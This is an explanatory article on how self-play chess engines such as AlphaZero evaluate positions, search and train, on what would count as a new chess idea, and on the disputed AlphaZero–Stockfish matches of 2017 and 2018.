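# Chess engines that teach themselves by self-play, and whether they have given chess new ideas

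## How chess engines judge positions, and what would count as a new idea

A chess engine is a computer program that chooses chess moves. Nearly every engine combines a search, which works through possible continuations of the game, with an evaluation, which gives a number to each position the search reaches. For decades people wrote the evaluation by hand, and engines of that kind overtook the best human players. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match. Vladimir Kramnik, a later world champion, writes in his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's *Man Versus Machine* (2018) that by around 2010 humans no longer had a chance.

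Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then presented AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. This DeepMind engine started with the rules and random play and learned everything else from games against itself. Other self-taught engines followed, and many players credit them with new strategic ideas. Whether an idea is new and whether players adopt it are separate questions. A new idea may be too hard for people to learn, and players may adopt ideas from an engine that earlier generations of players already knew.

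### Search and evaluation

Engines estimate how good a position is because chess is too large to calculate to the end. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position and games of about 40 moves, which gives some 10¹²⁰ possible continuations from the start. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Shannon proposed that a program instead look a few moves ahead and judge which side stands better from the features of the position it reaches.

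Claude Shannon's formula for judging a position gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each weak pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and then subtracts Black's total from White's. A formula like this, which people write and tune, is called a handcrafted evaluation.

Later programs had longer lists of terms. Stanback (1987), in *Heuristic descriptions for CHESS*, published the weights of the free program GNU Chess, in hundredths of a pawn. Suppose that early in a game White is a pawn up, but two white pawns stand one behind the other on the same file, or column (a "doubled" pawn). White's king stands on a file without pawns and has no pawn next to it. If everything else balances, and the king penalties apply at their maximum, the score comes out like this:

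| Feature | Points for White |
|---|---|
| One extra pawn | +100 |
| Doubled pawn | −12 |
| King on an open file | −23 |
| No pawn next to the king | −8 |
| Total | +57 |

White is ahead by a little over half a pawn. The weights are matters of opinion. Shannon's penalty for a doubled pawn is more than four times Stanback's, and Shannon called his figure a rough estimate. Stockfish, the conventional engine that AlphaZero faced in 2017, still used a weighted sum, but with many more features and with weights tuned partly by hand and partly automatically.

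Such a formula misleads in the middle of an exchange. Just after White captures a queen, White is nine points ahead, although Black will recapture on the next move. Engines therefore play out the captures first and score only quiet positions.

The search assumes each side will choose its best move. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine final positions. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score. The lowest scores after White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the move that leads to +1.

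Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer while scoring fewer positions. Suppose the program has scored all three replies to the first move and found that this move guarantees White +1. It turns to another move, and the first reply it tries scores −7. It can skip Black's other replies, because they cannot raise this move's score above −7 and White already has a move worth +1. If the first reply to the last move scores −6, the program drops that move too, after scoring five positions instead of nine. The order of the moves matters a great deal, because if the program had tried the −7 move first, the −6 move second and the +1 move last, it would have had to score all nine. Engines therefore run shallow searches first, so that the deeper ones can start with the moves likely to be best.

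### Ratings and neural networks

Comparisons between engines use the Elo scale, on which the difference *d* between two ratings predicts the expected score *E* of the higher-rated player. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, equally rated players have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A 100-point lead raises this to 0.64, a 200-point lead to 0.76 and a 400-point lead to 0.91. Different mixes of wins, draws and losses can produce the same score. For example, 0.64 over a hundred games could be 64 wins and 36 losses, or 28 wins and 72 draws. Strong engines draw often, and Silver and colleagues note that this tends to compress the rating scale.

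Shannon thought the chief weakness of his design was that the machine would not learn from its mistakes. He considered a higher-level program that would alter the weights according to the results of the machine's own games, but the methods he had thought of did not seem very practical. AlphaZero learns from its own games in this spirit, with a neural network in place of the formula. (Stockfish later acquired a small network of its own, of a type called NNUE, inside its alpha-beta search.)

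A neural network is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in the position as numbers. Each layer of the calculation multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sums, such as replacing negative ones with zero. The final output might be, for instance, one number for which side stands better. Training repeatedly makes slight changes to the weights so that the output moves closer to the right answer on a great many examples. A programmer can point to the place where GNU Chess subtracts 12 points for a doubled pawn, but whatever a network has learned about doubled pawns is spread over many weights. Anyone who wants to know its "ideas" has to infer them from its moves or from measurements of its inner workings.

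Even without explicit search, a network with 270 million weights built by Ruoss and colleagues plays at about 2750 Elo, a grandmaster's level, according to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). Its play drops closer to an amateur's level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that a network has knowledge that carries over to unfamiliar positions.

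### A new move, a revalued idea, a new concept

People who call an engine's play "creative" often treat several properties as one. Yang and Tuzhilin (2026), in *Towards Defining, Measuring and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications*, follow the philosopher Margaret Boden, who holds that a creative product must be new, valuable and surprising. None of these properties guarantees the others. Random lines on paper, for example, make a new drawing but usually a worthless one. Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new in all of history from ideas that are new only to the person who had them.

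That second distinction matters for engines that start from nothing. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes chess ideas that are new to an AI agent, to particular people or to everyone. During training, AlphaZero discovered for itself all twelve of the openings that Silver and colleagues identified as the most common in human play, but people already knew them. The claim that engines have given chess new ideas concerns what is new to people, which can be a new move, a revalued idea or a new concept.

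A **new move** is one that nobody has played before in a known position. Players name each square by the letter of its file, a to h from White's left, and the number of its rank, or row, 1 to 8 from White's side. They write a move as its number, a letter for the piece (K, Q, R, B, N for knight, none for a pawn) and the square it goes to. For example, 10.Re3 means White put a rook on e3 on move 10, and 23...a4 means Black advanced a pawn to a4 on move 23.

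In 2006 the program Deep Fritz played 10.Re3 against Kramnik, then world champion, in the last game of their match. According to ChessBase (2006), the position had arisen at least nine times in international tournaments, and White had tried six other moves in it. The rook went on to g3 to face Black's king, while the bishop on c1 had not yet moved. The grandmasters commentating were slow to see the sense in this and in several later moves, but eventually did, and Deep Fritz won the game and the match, 4–2. The move was new and surprising, but its value is less certain. The Washington Times (2006) said Kramnik handled the novelty well and blamed his defeat on a later pawn push, 23...a4. The move also introduced no new principle, since swinging a rook across the third rank towards the enemy king was a familiar attacking method.

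A **revalued idea** is one that people already know, but that an engine rates higher, or uses in more positions, than they did. Pushing the h-pawn up the edge of the board to attack a castled king is an old plan. GNU Chess's formula gave edge pawns a smaller bonus for advancing than central pawns, in line with the usual advice to beginners. Silver and colleagues printed ten of AlphaZero's games against Stockfish, and in all eight that AlphaZero played as White, its h-pawn reached h4 or went further. The researchers picked these games themselves, so they cannot establish how often AlphaZero plays this way, or whether human masters would have played differently in the same positions. Showing that AlphaZero revalued the idea would require knowing both.

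A new idea must also be new compared with human play, not just with older engines. Müller and Schaeffer report that most programs of the early 1990s would rarely let positional considerations outweigh the value of a pawn. By then, generations of human masters had sacrificed pawns for lasting pressure, so an engine that does this looks revolutionary only next to those programs.

A **new concept** is a reusable piece of chess knowledge that humans did not have before. For example, after the First World War, Aron Nimzowitsch and others in the "hypermodern" school challenged the rule that a player should occupy the centre with pawns, arguing that pieces could control it from a distance. This idea applies to many openings and a teacher can state it in a sentence, whereas the move 10.Re3 applies to only one position.

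Feng and colleagues observe that most creativity in chess comes from applying existing concepts in new ways. If so, new concepts should be the rarest of the three, and a claim to have found one needs the most support. The concept has to work across many positions, and a search of earlier human play has to find no examples of it.

### Why people miss good moves

The psychologists Gobet and Sala argue in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (2019) that game-playing programs have uncovered clear limits in human creativity. Both of their chess examples predate the era of self-taught engines. In the second game of the 1997 match against Kasparov, Deep Blue built up a positional advantage and then denied him any counterplay. Kasparov was so surprised that he accused IBM of cheating, and he maintained the charge for nearly 20 years. In 2006, Deep Fritz played a rook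 manoeuvre against Kramnik that they regard as a very creative way of provoking weaknesses around his king.

The 1997 game is weak evidence of a new idea. Strong players had long won games by squeezing an opponent this way, and people were shocked because a computer did it. Kramnik later ran the games of that match through Fritz on a laptop and found that in positional decisions, Fritz usually chose a slightly better move than Deep Blue.

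Gobet and Sala use the board game Go to discuss self-taught programs. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to the program AlphaGo Master in 2017 and concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which learned by self-play alone, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Gobet and Sala give no example of a self-taught chess engine, although AlphaZero had appeared by the time they wrote. Their chess evidence supports the claim that computers play good moves that experts dismiss. Whether self-play adds anything to that in chess remains open.

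They offer two explanations for the human failures. The first is Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality, which holds that limits of knowledge and computing capacity constrain every decision. The second is the Einstellung effect, in which thinking of a familiar solution makes a better one hard to find. In an experiment with chess players, the effect lowered the affected group's playing strength by about one standard deviation compared with a control group.

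The two explanations lead to different expectations about whether players can learn an idea they missed. If they missed it out of habit, they can pick it up once somebody points it out, but if it rests on long calculation, they may admire the move and still be unable to use the idea, since the next position will need its own long calculation.

Search already partly solves the problem of habit. Müller and Schaeffer point out that programs consider all moves, so they do not rule out unorthodox ones, and that some moves that looked weak turned out to be strong. But a handcrafted evaluation still scores the resulting positions by human rules. Self-play removes those rules too, which is the reason to expect more from AlphaZero than from Deep Fritz.

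### Three tests of adoption

Adoption means players use an idea more because they saw it in an engine's play. Using it at the same time as the engine is not enough. Three tests help to tell the two cases apart.

The first is that players use the idea more after seeing the engine's games. Checking this requires counting how often they chose it before they could have seen those games, in positions that allowed it. For AlphaZero, 2017 is a convenient cutoff because its games date from that year, and it could not have started a rise that began in 2014.

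The second is that the rise can be traced to the engine. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (2023), a statistical analysis of five decades of high-level games, tests whether a player's choice depends on how common a move already is, how often it wins and whether the very top players use it. Any of these could spread an h-pawn push without help from an engine. A player's own account would be better evidence than the rise alone, as would a change that matches the engine's preferences in detail where they differ from older human practice. Working with an engine is weak evidence by itself, since a player may use it for other purposes. Kramnik used computers regularly from the mid-1990s, but mostly to check his analysis for blunders.

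The third is that players who use the idea do better. The Elo formula allows a fairer comparison than raw results, because the strongest players may be the first to take up an idea and would have won more games anyway. A player rated 100 points above the opposition is expected to average 0.64 points per game on rating alone, so only a score above that counts in the idea's favour.

Even a real benefit from a new idea may be hard to detect. For many strategies, the 2023 analysis found no strong tendency to copy successful moves, and often a tendency to avoid popular ones, which it attributes to professionals preparing openings with their opponents' likely preparation in mind. An idea may therefore score well while it is rare and lose its advantage once opponents have prepared a reply. The benefit would be largest in the first months, when there are the fewest games from which to measure it.

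## How an engine learns chess from self-play alone

AlphaZero learns chess by repeating one cycle. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search uses these suggestions and estimates to find better moves than the network would pick alone, and the engine plays whole games against itself with those moves. Training then adjusts the network's weights slightly, so that its suggestions come closer to the moves the search chose and its estimates come closer to the results of the games. The updated network guides the next searches.

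The method comes from Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind then generalised into AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go separately, with nearly identical settings.

### Turning a position into numbers

AlphaZero's network receives a position as 119 grids, each with one number for every square of the board. One grid has a 1 wherever the player to move has a pawn and a 0 everywhere else. Twelve such grids cover the six types of piece for both players. Two more mark whether the position has occurred before, because a third occurrence is a draw. The program includes these 14 grids for the current position and for each of the seven before it, which makes 112. The last seven grids each hold the same number on every square: one for the colour of the player to move, one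 for the number of moves played, four for castling rights, and one for the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, because 50 moves without either also make a draw. The input totals 8 × 8 × 119 = 7,616 numbers and includes no piece values or measure of king safety.

AlphaZero kept the network design of AlphaGo Zero. Each layer computes new numbers for a square from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Information about a rook on a1 needs seven layers to reach a8, and the smaller of AlphaGo Zero's two networks had 39 layers. In the 2017 AlphaZero preprint, Silver and colleagues note that this design suits Go better than chess, because in chess a queen can cross the board in one move and pawns only move forward.

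The network has two outputs, which the papers write as (p, v) = f_θ(s). Here s is the position and θ is the network's weights.

The policy p gives a probability to each move. The network describes a move as a starting square and one of 73 ways of leaving it: up to seven squares in any of eight directions (56 ways), a knight's jump (8), or promoting a pawn to a rook, bishop or knight (9). That makes 64 × 73 = 4,672 outputs, many of them for moves that would run off the board. The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.

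The value v is the expected result for the player to move, on a scale where a loss is −1, a draw is 0 and a win is 1. Before training, the weights are random, so neither output carries any information about chess.

### How the search chooses what to look at

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. In training it runs 800 simulations for every move. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and its policy gives probabilities for the next moves. The program then carries the value v back along the path and updates the average for each move, changing the sign at every step because a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other. If the new position is checkmate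 or a draw, the program uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate.

At each position on the way down, the search chooses the move with the largest

Q(s,a) + C · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

- s is the position and a is one of the legal moves.
- Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that simulations have reached after move a, from the point of view of the player choosing. It is 0 for a move that no simulation has tried.
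- P(s,a) is the probability that the network's policy gave the move.
- N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have chosen the move, and N(s) is the number that have passed through the position.
- C is a constant that sets how much weight the second term gets.

Q is larger for moves that have turned out well so far. The second term is larger for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move.

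Suppose that C = 1.25 and the search has run 100 simulations from a position, so that √N(s) = 10. The policy gave move A a probability of 0.50. The search has visited it 60 times, with an average value of 0.10. Move B got a probability of only 0.05. The search has visited it 9 times, with an average of 0.15. Their scores are:

A: 0.10 + 1.25 × 0.50 × 10 / 61 = 0.20

B: 0.15 + 1.25 × 0.05 × 10 / 10 = 0.21

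The search visits B next, although the network gave A ten times the probability. If that visit finds a strong reply for the opponent and returns a value of −0.85, B's average drops from 0.15 to 0.05, its score drops to 0.11, and the search goes back to A.

Suppose that B continues to do well. The table shows the search of the same position up to 800 simulations, assuming for simplicity that both averages stay the same and that the remaining moves did badly enough to get no more visits.

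| Simulations | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to all other moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 9 | 31 |
| 400 | about 214 | about 155 | 31 |
| 800 | about 327 | about 442 | 31 |

B overtakes A after roughly 560 simulations. A search that stopped at 400 would still have favoured A, so the number of simulations affects what the engine can find. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, Science, 2018) shows a search of this kind from a game against Stockfish, followed from 100 to a million simulations. On move 30, AlphaZero considered pushing a pawn to c6 but eventually pushed the d-pawn to d5.

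Alpha-beta search scores a move by the single best line of play for both sides, while AlphaZero averages its evaluations of all the positions it has searched after the move. The average reacts more slowly to a refutation, because earlier, more favourable lines still count until the search has visited the strong reply enough times. But according to the 2017 preprint, averaging also tends to cancel out the large errors that a neural network occasionally makes, whereas alpha-beta search tends to carry the biggest of them up to the top of the tree because it looks for extremes.

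### How an unlikely move becomes a likely one

After the 800 simulations, AlphaZero turns the visit counts into shares, written π in the papers. In the example, B has 442 of 800 visits, or 55%, and A has 41%. AlphaZero uses these shares to choose its move, plays it, and repeats the process from each new position until the game ends. It stores every position of the game with its shares π and the final result z, which is 1, 0 or −1 for a win, draw or loss for the player who was to move.

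Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term, (z − v)², penalises wrong estimates of the result. If the network estimates 0.10 and the player goes on to win, the term is 0.81, and if the game is drawn it is 0.01. One game is a noisy guide, since a player can win from a bad position if the opponent blunders, but the noise averages out over many games. If positions of some type led to three wins, six draws and one loss, the estimate with the smallest total penalty is 0.2, which is the average result.

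The second term, −π·log p, penalises a policy that differs from the search's shares. The program multiplies each move's share π by the logarithm of its probability p, adds up the products and reverses the sign. With the old probabilities of 0.50 for A and 0.05 for B, the two moves contribute 1.93 to the loss. If the network gave them 0.41 and 0.55, they would contribute 0.69. Training therefore pushes B's probability up and A's down.

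The last term, c‖θ‖², is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant c (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero). It keeps the weights from growing large, which helps stop the network from memorising its training positions.

Each training step averages the loss over 4,096 positions and changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, so no single position moves the network all the way to the new shares. After many steps, the network gives a higher initial probability to B and to similar moves in similar positions. The next search then uses its early visits on B and has more left for the moves that follow.

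Learning from self-play works as long as the search plays better than the network does alone. Silver and colleagues measured this gap in Go, where AlphaGo Zero's network rated 3,055 Elo when it always played its most probable move and 5,185 with search. The gap is also large in chess. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small AlphaZero-style network from random weights in two and a half days on a machine with eight graphics processors. On a scale that Braun set with versions of Stockfish, the network reached 1,658 Elo without search and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move.

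The cycle can therefore arrive at a move that no person suggested and that the network first rated as unlikely. The move only needs to lead to positions with good estimates, which the network learned to make from the results of earlier games. But if the network misjudges the positions after B, the search will usually misjudge B too, and only a deeper search or the results of actual games can correct the mistake.

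AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, provides evidence that self-play leads to a different style of play from imitating humans. DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human players. It picked the human professional's move in 54% of test positions, compared with 49% for the self-taught network of the same size. Yet the self-taught program beat the imitator within its first 24 hours of training. Self-play therefore produced good Go that was less like human Go, but the differences didn't necessarily come from new concepts, since a stronger player can also disagree with professionals by applying familiar ideas more accurately.

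### Making the engine try moves it rates poorly

The worked example depended on B having a probability of 0.05. If the network gave a good move a probability of 0.001, the move's score before its first visit would be only 1.25 × 0.001 × 28.3 = 0.035, even after 800 simulations. That is far below the other moves' scores, so the search would never try the move and the network would never learn that it was good.

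AlphaZero's designers dealt with this by adding random noise. Before each search in training, the program replaces the network's probability p for each move in the current position with 0.75p + 0.25η. The numbers η are random shares that add up to 1 over the legal moves, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of dividing a whole at random. With the setting used for chess, 0.3, a few moves get most of the noise in any one search. If our neglected move gets a share of 0.2, its probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.05. After 100 simulations its score would then be 0.63, and the search would have tried it long before that. If the move is bad, its average will fall and the search will drop it again.

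The program also picks its moves at random early in the game. *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero* (erenon, 2018), posted on GitHub, reproduces the team's published pseudocode, an outline of the program that includes its settings. For the first 30 moves, counting both sides, the program picks each move with a probability equal to its share of visits. After that it plays the most visited move. In the example above, it would still play A 41% of the time early in a game. This gives the network a wider range of openings to learn from, although noise and random move choices do not guarantee that self-play will reach every kind of position.

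### How much training, and how fast strength grew

The 2017 preprint and the 2018 Science paper agree on most of the figures for chess:

| | AlphaZero's chess training |
|---|---|
| Games of self-play | 44 million |
| Search per move | 800 simulations, about 40 milliseconds |
| Training steps | 700,000, with 4,096 positions each |
| Duration | about 9 hours |
| Chips playing the games | 5,000 first-generation TPUs |
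| Chips training the network | 64 second-generation TPUs (preprint), 16 (Science) |

TPUs, or tensor processing units, are Google's own chips for neural networks. Playing the games took far more of them than training did. Five thousand chips running for nine hours is 45,000 chip-hours, or more than five years of work for a single chip. The 700,000 training steps used about 2.9 billion positions in total, counting a position again each time the program reused it.

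Self-play and training ran at the same time. According to the pseudocode, the 5,000 players always used the latest network and sent their finished games to a store that kept the most recent million. The training process drew positions at random from this store and released an updated network every 1,000 steps. AlphaGo Zero had used a new network for self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one. AlphaZero dropped this test, so a network that had got worse could in principle produce bad games and then train on them. But Silver and colleagues report in the Science paper that independent training runs all reached similar strength.

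In games at one second per move, AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training, at about step 300,000 of 700,000. In shogi it passed the champion program Elmo sooner, at about step 110,000. The preprint and the Science paper give the same timings for chess, but for the full training in Go the preprint gives 34 hours and the Science paper gives 13 days.

A random network can't learn anything useful from its own estimates at first, so its first useful lessons probably come from the ends of games. A position one move from checkmate nearly always leads to the same result, so its value is easy to learn. Once the network can recognise such positions, the search can aim for them from a few moves earlier, and those earlier positions become learnable too. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes self-play as a natural curriculum, with examples ordered from easy to hard.

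The drawback is that every game starts from the opening position, where the network has the least information to guide it. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) gives this as one reason AlphaZero needs so much computing. Some researchers have instead started self-play near the end of the game and gradually moved the starting point back towards the opening, which speeds up early training.

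An engine may not learn ideas in the same order as people do. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played Go much like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. At 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and influence, and at 70 hours it played balanced games with several battles at once. But it learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that people learn as beginners, much later than other basic ideas.

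### What people still supplied

DeepMind's descriptions of these programs vary in how much they promise. The title of the AlphaGo Zero paper has "without Human Knowledge". The Science paper narrows this to domain-specific human knowledge or data, meaning knowledge about the particular game. In DeepMind's announcement, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, wrote that it began with no built-in knowledge except the basic rules. These statements can be checked against what the researchers decided in advance:

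| Supplied by people | What it settled |
|---|---|
| Rules of chess | Legal moves, when a game ends and who has won, both in real games and inside the search |
| Input and output encoding | The 119 grids and the 4,672 possible moves, shaped to fit the board |
| Network design | Layers that combine neighbouring squares, and how many of them |
| Exploration noise | How much noise, how uneven, and for how many moves the program draws lots |
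| Search constants | The value of C, 800 simulations per move, the starting value of an untried move |
| Training settings | Length of training, speed of learning at each stage, a limit on the length of games |

The preprint gives its own list of the chess knowledge built into the engine, including the rules, the grids, the typical number of legal moves (used to set the noise) and the limit on game length. In the pseudocode, a game longer than 512 moves, counting both sides, is a draw. The list leaves out the network's depth and the search constants because they are not knowledge about chess. That is reasonable, but they still affect what the engine learns.

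The constant C is not quite constant in the pseudocode. It is about 1.25 at the start of a search, 1.29 after 800 simulations and 5.2 after a million, so a very long search explores more widely. The pseudocode also records values on a scale from 0 to 1, where the worked example used −1 to 1. On the 0 to 1 scale, the averages of A and B become 0.55 and 0.575, so the gap between them halves while the exploration term stays the same size. A now scores 0.65 and B scores 0.64, so the search looks at A. B, the better move, would still come to the front on this scale, but it would take more rounds of training. It would have only about 29% of the visits after 800 simulations. If the network learned each search's shares exactly and the averages held, B's share would rise to 42% in the next round and 55% in the one after.

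Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* describes several departures from the original. The network now gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and estimates how many moves are left in the game. Lc0's developers also replaced the layers that combine information from neighbouring squares with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The search now gives untried moves a starting value somewhat below that of the current position, instead of the value of a draw, on the reasoning that a move it has not yet tried is probably worse than those it has.

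People contributed more than a computer, so the phrase "without human knowledge" is not literally true, but it is much closer to the truth if it means that nobody told the engine how to play well. Nothing in the table ranks one chess plan above another, and AlphaZero had no human games, opening book, piece values or advice about king safety. The best support for this reading is that the same search settings and network design worked for chess, shogi and Go. The researchers adjusted only the exploration noise and, in the Science version, the learning-rate schedule. Settings that work for three such different games can hardly contain much advice about chess. DeepMind had also found AlphaGo Zero's search constants with an automatic procedure that looked for the strongest play in Go.

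Self-play was not new, as the backgammon program TD-Gammon had reached master level with it by 1994. But earlier chess programs that taught themselves had more human help. According to the preprint, a program called Meep started from random weights, learned from self-play and beat human international masters in 13 of 15 games, but its evaluation was a weighted sum of features that people had chosen. Giraffe used a neural network and reached a similar standard, with maps of attacked and defended squares as part of its input. Both programs also relied on an alpha-beta search with many human refinements.

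This difference affects the kinds of idea an engine can produce. A program like Meep can discover that a feature on its list deserves more weight than people thought, which is a revalued idea. It cannot add features to the list. AlphaZero's network builds its own features from the raw positions of the pieces, so it could form a new concept, but its training does not reward novelty and it may only rebuild concepts that people already have.

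The most important chess knowledge that people gave AlphaZero's search was the rules. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, searches without them. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how MuZero turns the position into a list of numbers and learns to predict how that list changes after each move. Its search uses these predictions instead of real chess positions, and the program still plays at a superhuman level.

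## AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero against Stockfish

DeepMind tested AlphaZero against Stockfish 8, which had won the 2016 season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online tournament that many people regard as the unofficial world championship for engines. Stockfish 8 used a handcrafted evaluation and many human-designed rules about which moves its alpha-beta search should examine more deeply.

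### The match of 2017

The two engines played 100 games. Silver and colleagues give the results by colour, and the Elo formula turned round, d = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E)), converts each score into a rating difference:

| AlphaZero's colour | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25 | 25 | 0 | 75% | 191 |
| Black | 3 | 47 | 0 | 53% | 21 |
| Both | 28 | 72 | 0 | 64% | 100 |

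White has the advantage of moving first, so the combined figure is the fair measure of strength. A lead of 100 points is clear but not overwhelming, since Stockfish drew nearly three games in four. Luck may also have affected the result of a 100-game match. If the games were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from about 68 to 134 points.

Each engine had exactly one minute per move and could not think during its opponent's turn. AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four TPUs. Stockfish ran on ordinary processors with 64 threads (parallel streams of calculation) and a one-gigabyte hash table, which stores positions the engine has already searched so that it need not search them again when a different order of moves leads to them. Silver and colleagues wrote that they chose the settings to match the conditions of computer chess tournaments.

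### What the chess programmers objected to

Chess programmers disputed that within days. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, told Chess.com that the results were "not particularly meaningful" by themselves (reposted on Lichess by Pineta in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*). Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical moments and use extra time on them, and a fixed minute per move made that work useless. In The Register's *Checkmate* (2017), the computer scientist and chess master Jose Camacho Collados pointed out that nearly all competitions, for both people and engines, give each player a total amount of time to divide among their moves. In the thread *Historic Milestone* on the programmers' forum TalkChess, one user estimated that the fixed time weakened Stockfish by 20 to 30 Elo points.

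The same user called one gigabyte of hash memory "(very) suboptimal" for 64 threads. (ChessBase gave the figure as 32 megabytes, but the preprint lists one gigabyte.) Stockfish searched about 70 million positions per second, or 4.2 billion in a minute, so the hash table had room for about a quarter of a byte per position. Many of those positions were repeats, but the table could still hold only a small fraction of the rest. Running 64 threads could also weaken an engine that nobody had tuned for so many.

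Stockfish 8 was more than a year old by then, and newer development versions were already over 40 points stronger in fast test games. The preprint also leaves unclear whether Stockfish had an opening book, a stored list of prepared first moves. Critics assumed that it did not. If they were right, Stockfish had to work out each opening during the game, while AlphaZero's policy had already been trained on 44 million games from the same starting position.

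AlphaZero and Stockfish ran on such different hardware that there was no obvious way to make the match equal. In the TalkChess thread *Reactions about AlphaZero from top GMs*, one user quoted Romstad's summary that the match was "very much a comparison of apples to orangutans". Another thought it silly to quibble about the time control after a score of 28–0.

The critics estimated that the time control accounted for 30 points of AlphaZero's 100-point lead and the older version of Stockfish for 40. That leaves 30 points unexplained, even if the two effects simply add up. But nobody had measured how much the small hash table weakened Stockfish, and only another match could do that.

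### The match of 2018

The Science paper of December 2018 reported a much larger match, together with several smaller ones aimed at particular complaints:

| Objection to the 2017 match | What DeepMind did in 2018 |
|---|---|
| One minute for every move | Three hours for each player, plus 15 seconds per move |
| 64 threads and a small hash table | 44 processor cores and Stockfish's settings from the TCEC championship |
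| An old version of Stockfish | Stockfish 8 again in the main match, and a separate match against the development version of 13 January 2018 |
| No opening book | A separate match against a Stockfish variant with a strong book |
| Different hardware | Still four TPUs against ordinary processors |

AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games in the main match, drew 839 and lost 6. Its score of 57.45% converts to a lead of about 52 Elo points, and the longer match narrows the 95% interval to roughly 44–60 points. Silver and colleagues write that AlphaZero also won its matches against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with an opening book "by a large margin". Addressing the complaints that Stockfish had been handicapped and outdated therefore did not reverse the result.

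Still, the lead was about half what it had been, and the reason is uncertain. In 2017 Silver and colleagues had found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. The 2018 match gave the engines more time, about three and a quarter minutes per move in a 60-move game, so the lead should have grown. The smaller lead suggests that the 2017 settings had hurt Stockfish, as the programmers said. But longer thinking also leads to more draws, which push any score towards 50%, so the settings may not explain the whole difference.

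Other matches tested whether AlphaZero was strong only in openings it preferred. It beat Stockfish from each of the most common human openings and from the opening positions used in the 2016 TCEC final. Both engines lost more games from the TCEC positions, because many of these give one side an advantage. When Stockfish used an opening book, AlphaZero had to vary its first moves at random, because the book always gave the same replies and the engines would otherwise have repeated whole games. This variation led to some of its losses.

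The 2018 experiments could not settle whether the hardware comparison was fair. Stockfish cannot use TPUs or graphics cards, and AlphaZero's network would be very slow on ordinary processors. Silver and colleagues therefore ran each program on the hardware its developers had designed it for, and estimated that one of their TPUs was about as fast as a Titan V, a graphics card that anybody could buy. DeepMind also ran every match itself and never released AlphaZero, so Stockfish's developers could not choose their own settings and play it again.

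### Sixty thousand positions against sixty million

In the 2018 match, AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero also won a match with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, examining roughly one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero compensates for searching fewer positions by concentrating on the most promising moves, which they call "arguably a more humanlike approach".

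The position counts support the claim that AlphaZero gets more out of each position, since an engine that examines so few must choose them well, judge them well, or both. But they do not show that AlphaZero calculates less, because the two engines do different amounts of work per position. If Stockfish's 44 cores ran at about 3 billion cycles per second, Stockfish spent some 2,200 cycles on each position. A large network needs vastly more work for a single evaluation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 12.5 billion arithmetic operations for a network that Leela Chess Zero used in tournaments. AlphaZero's network was much smaller, but it still did far more arithmetic per position than Stockfish's formula.

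AlphaZero's play is "humanlike" only in a limited sense, because it searches far more positions than any grandmaster can. With three and a quarter minutes per move, it looked at nearly 12 million positions each time. A move found this way may rest on calculation that a person cannot repeat.

### Leela Chess Zero

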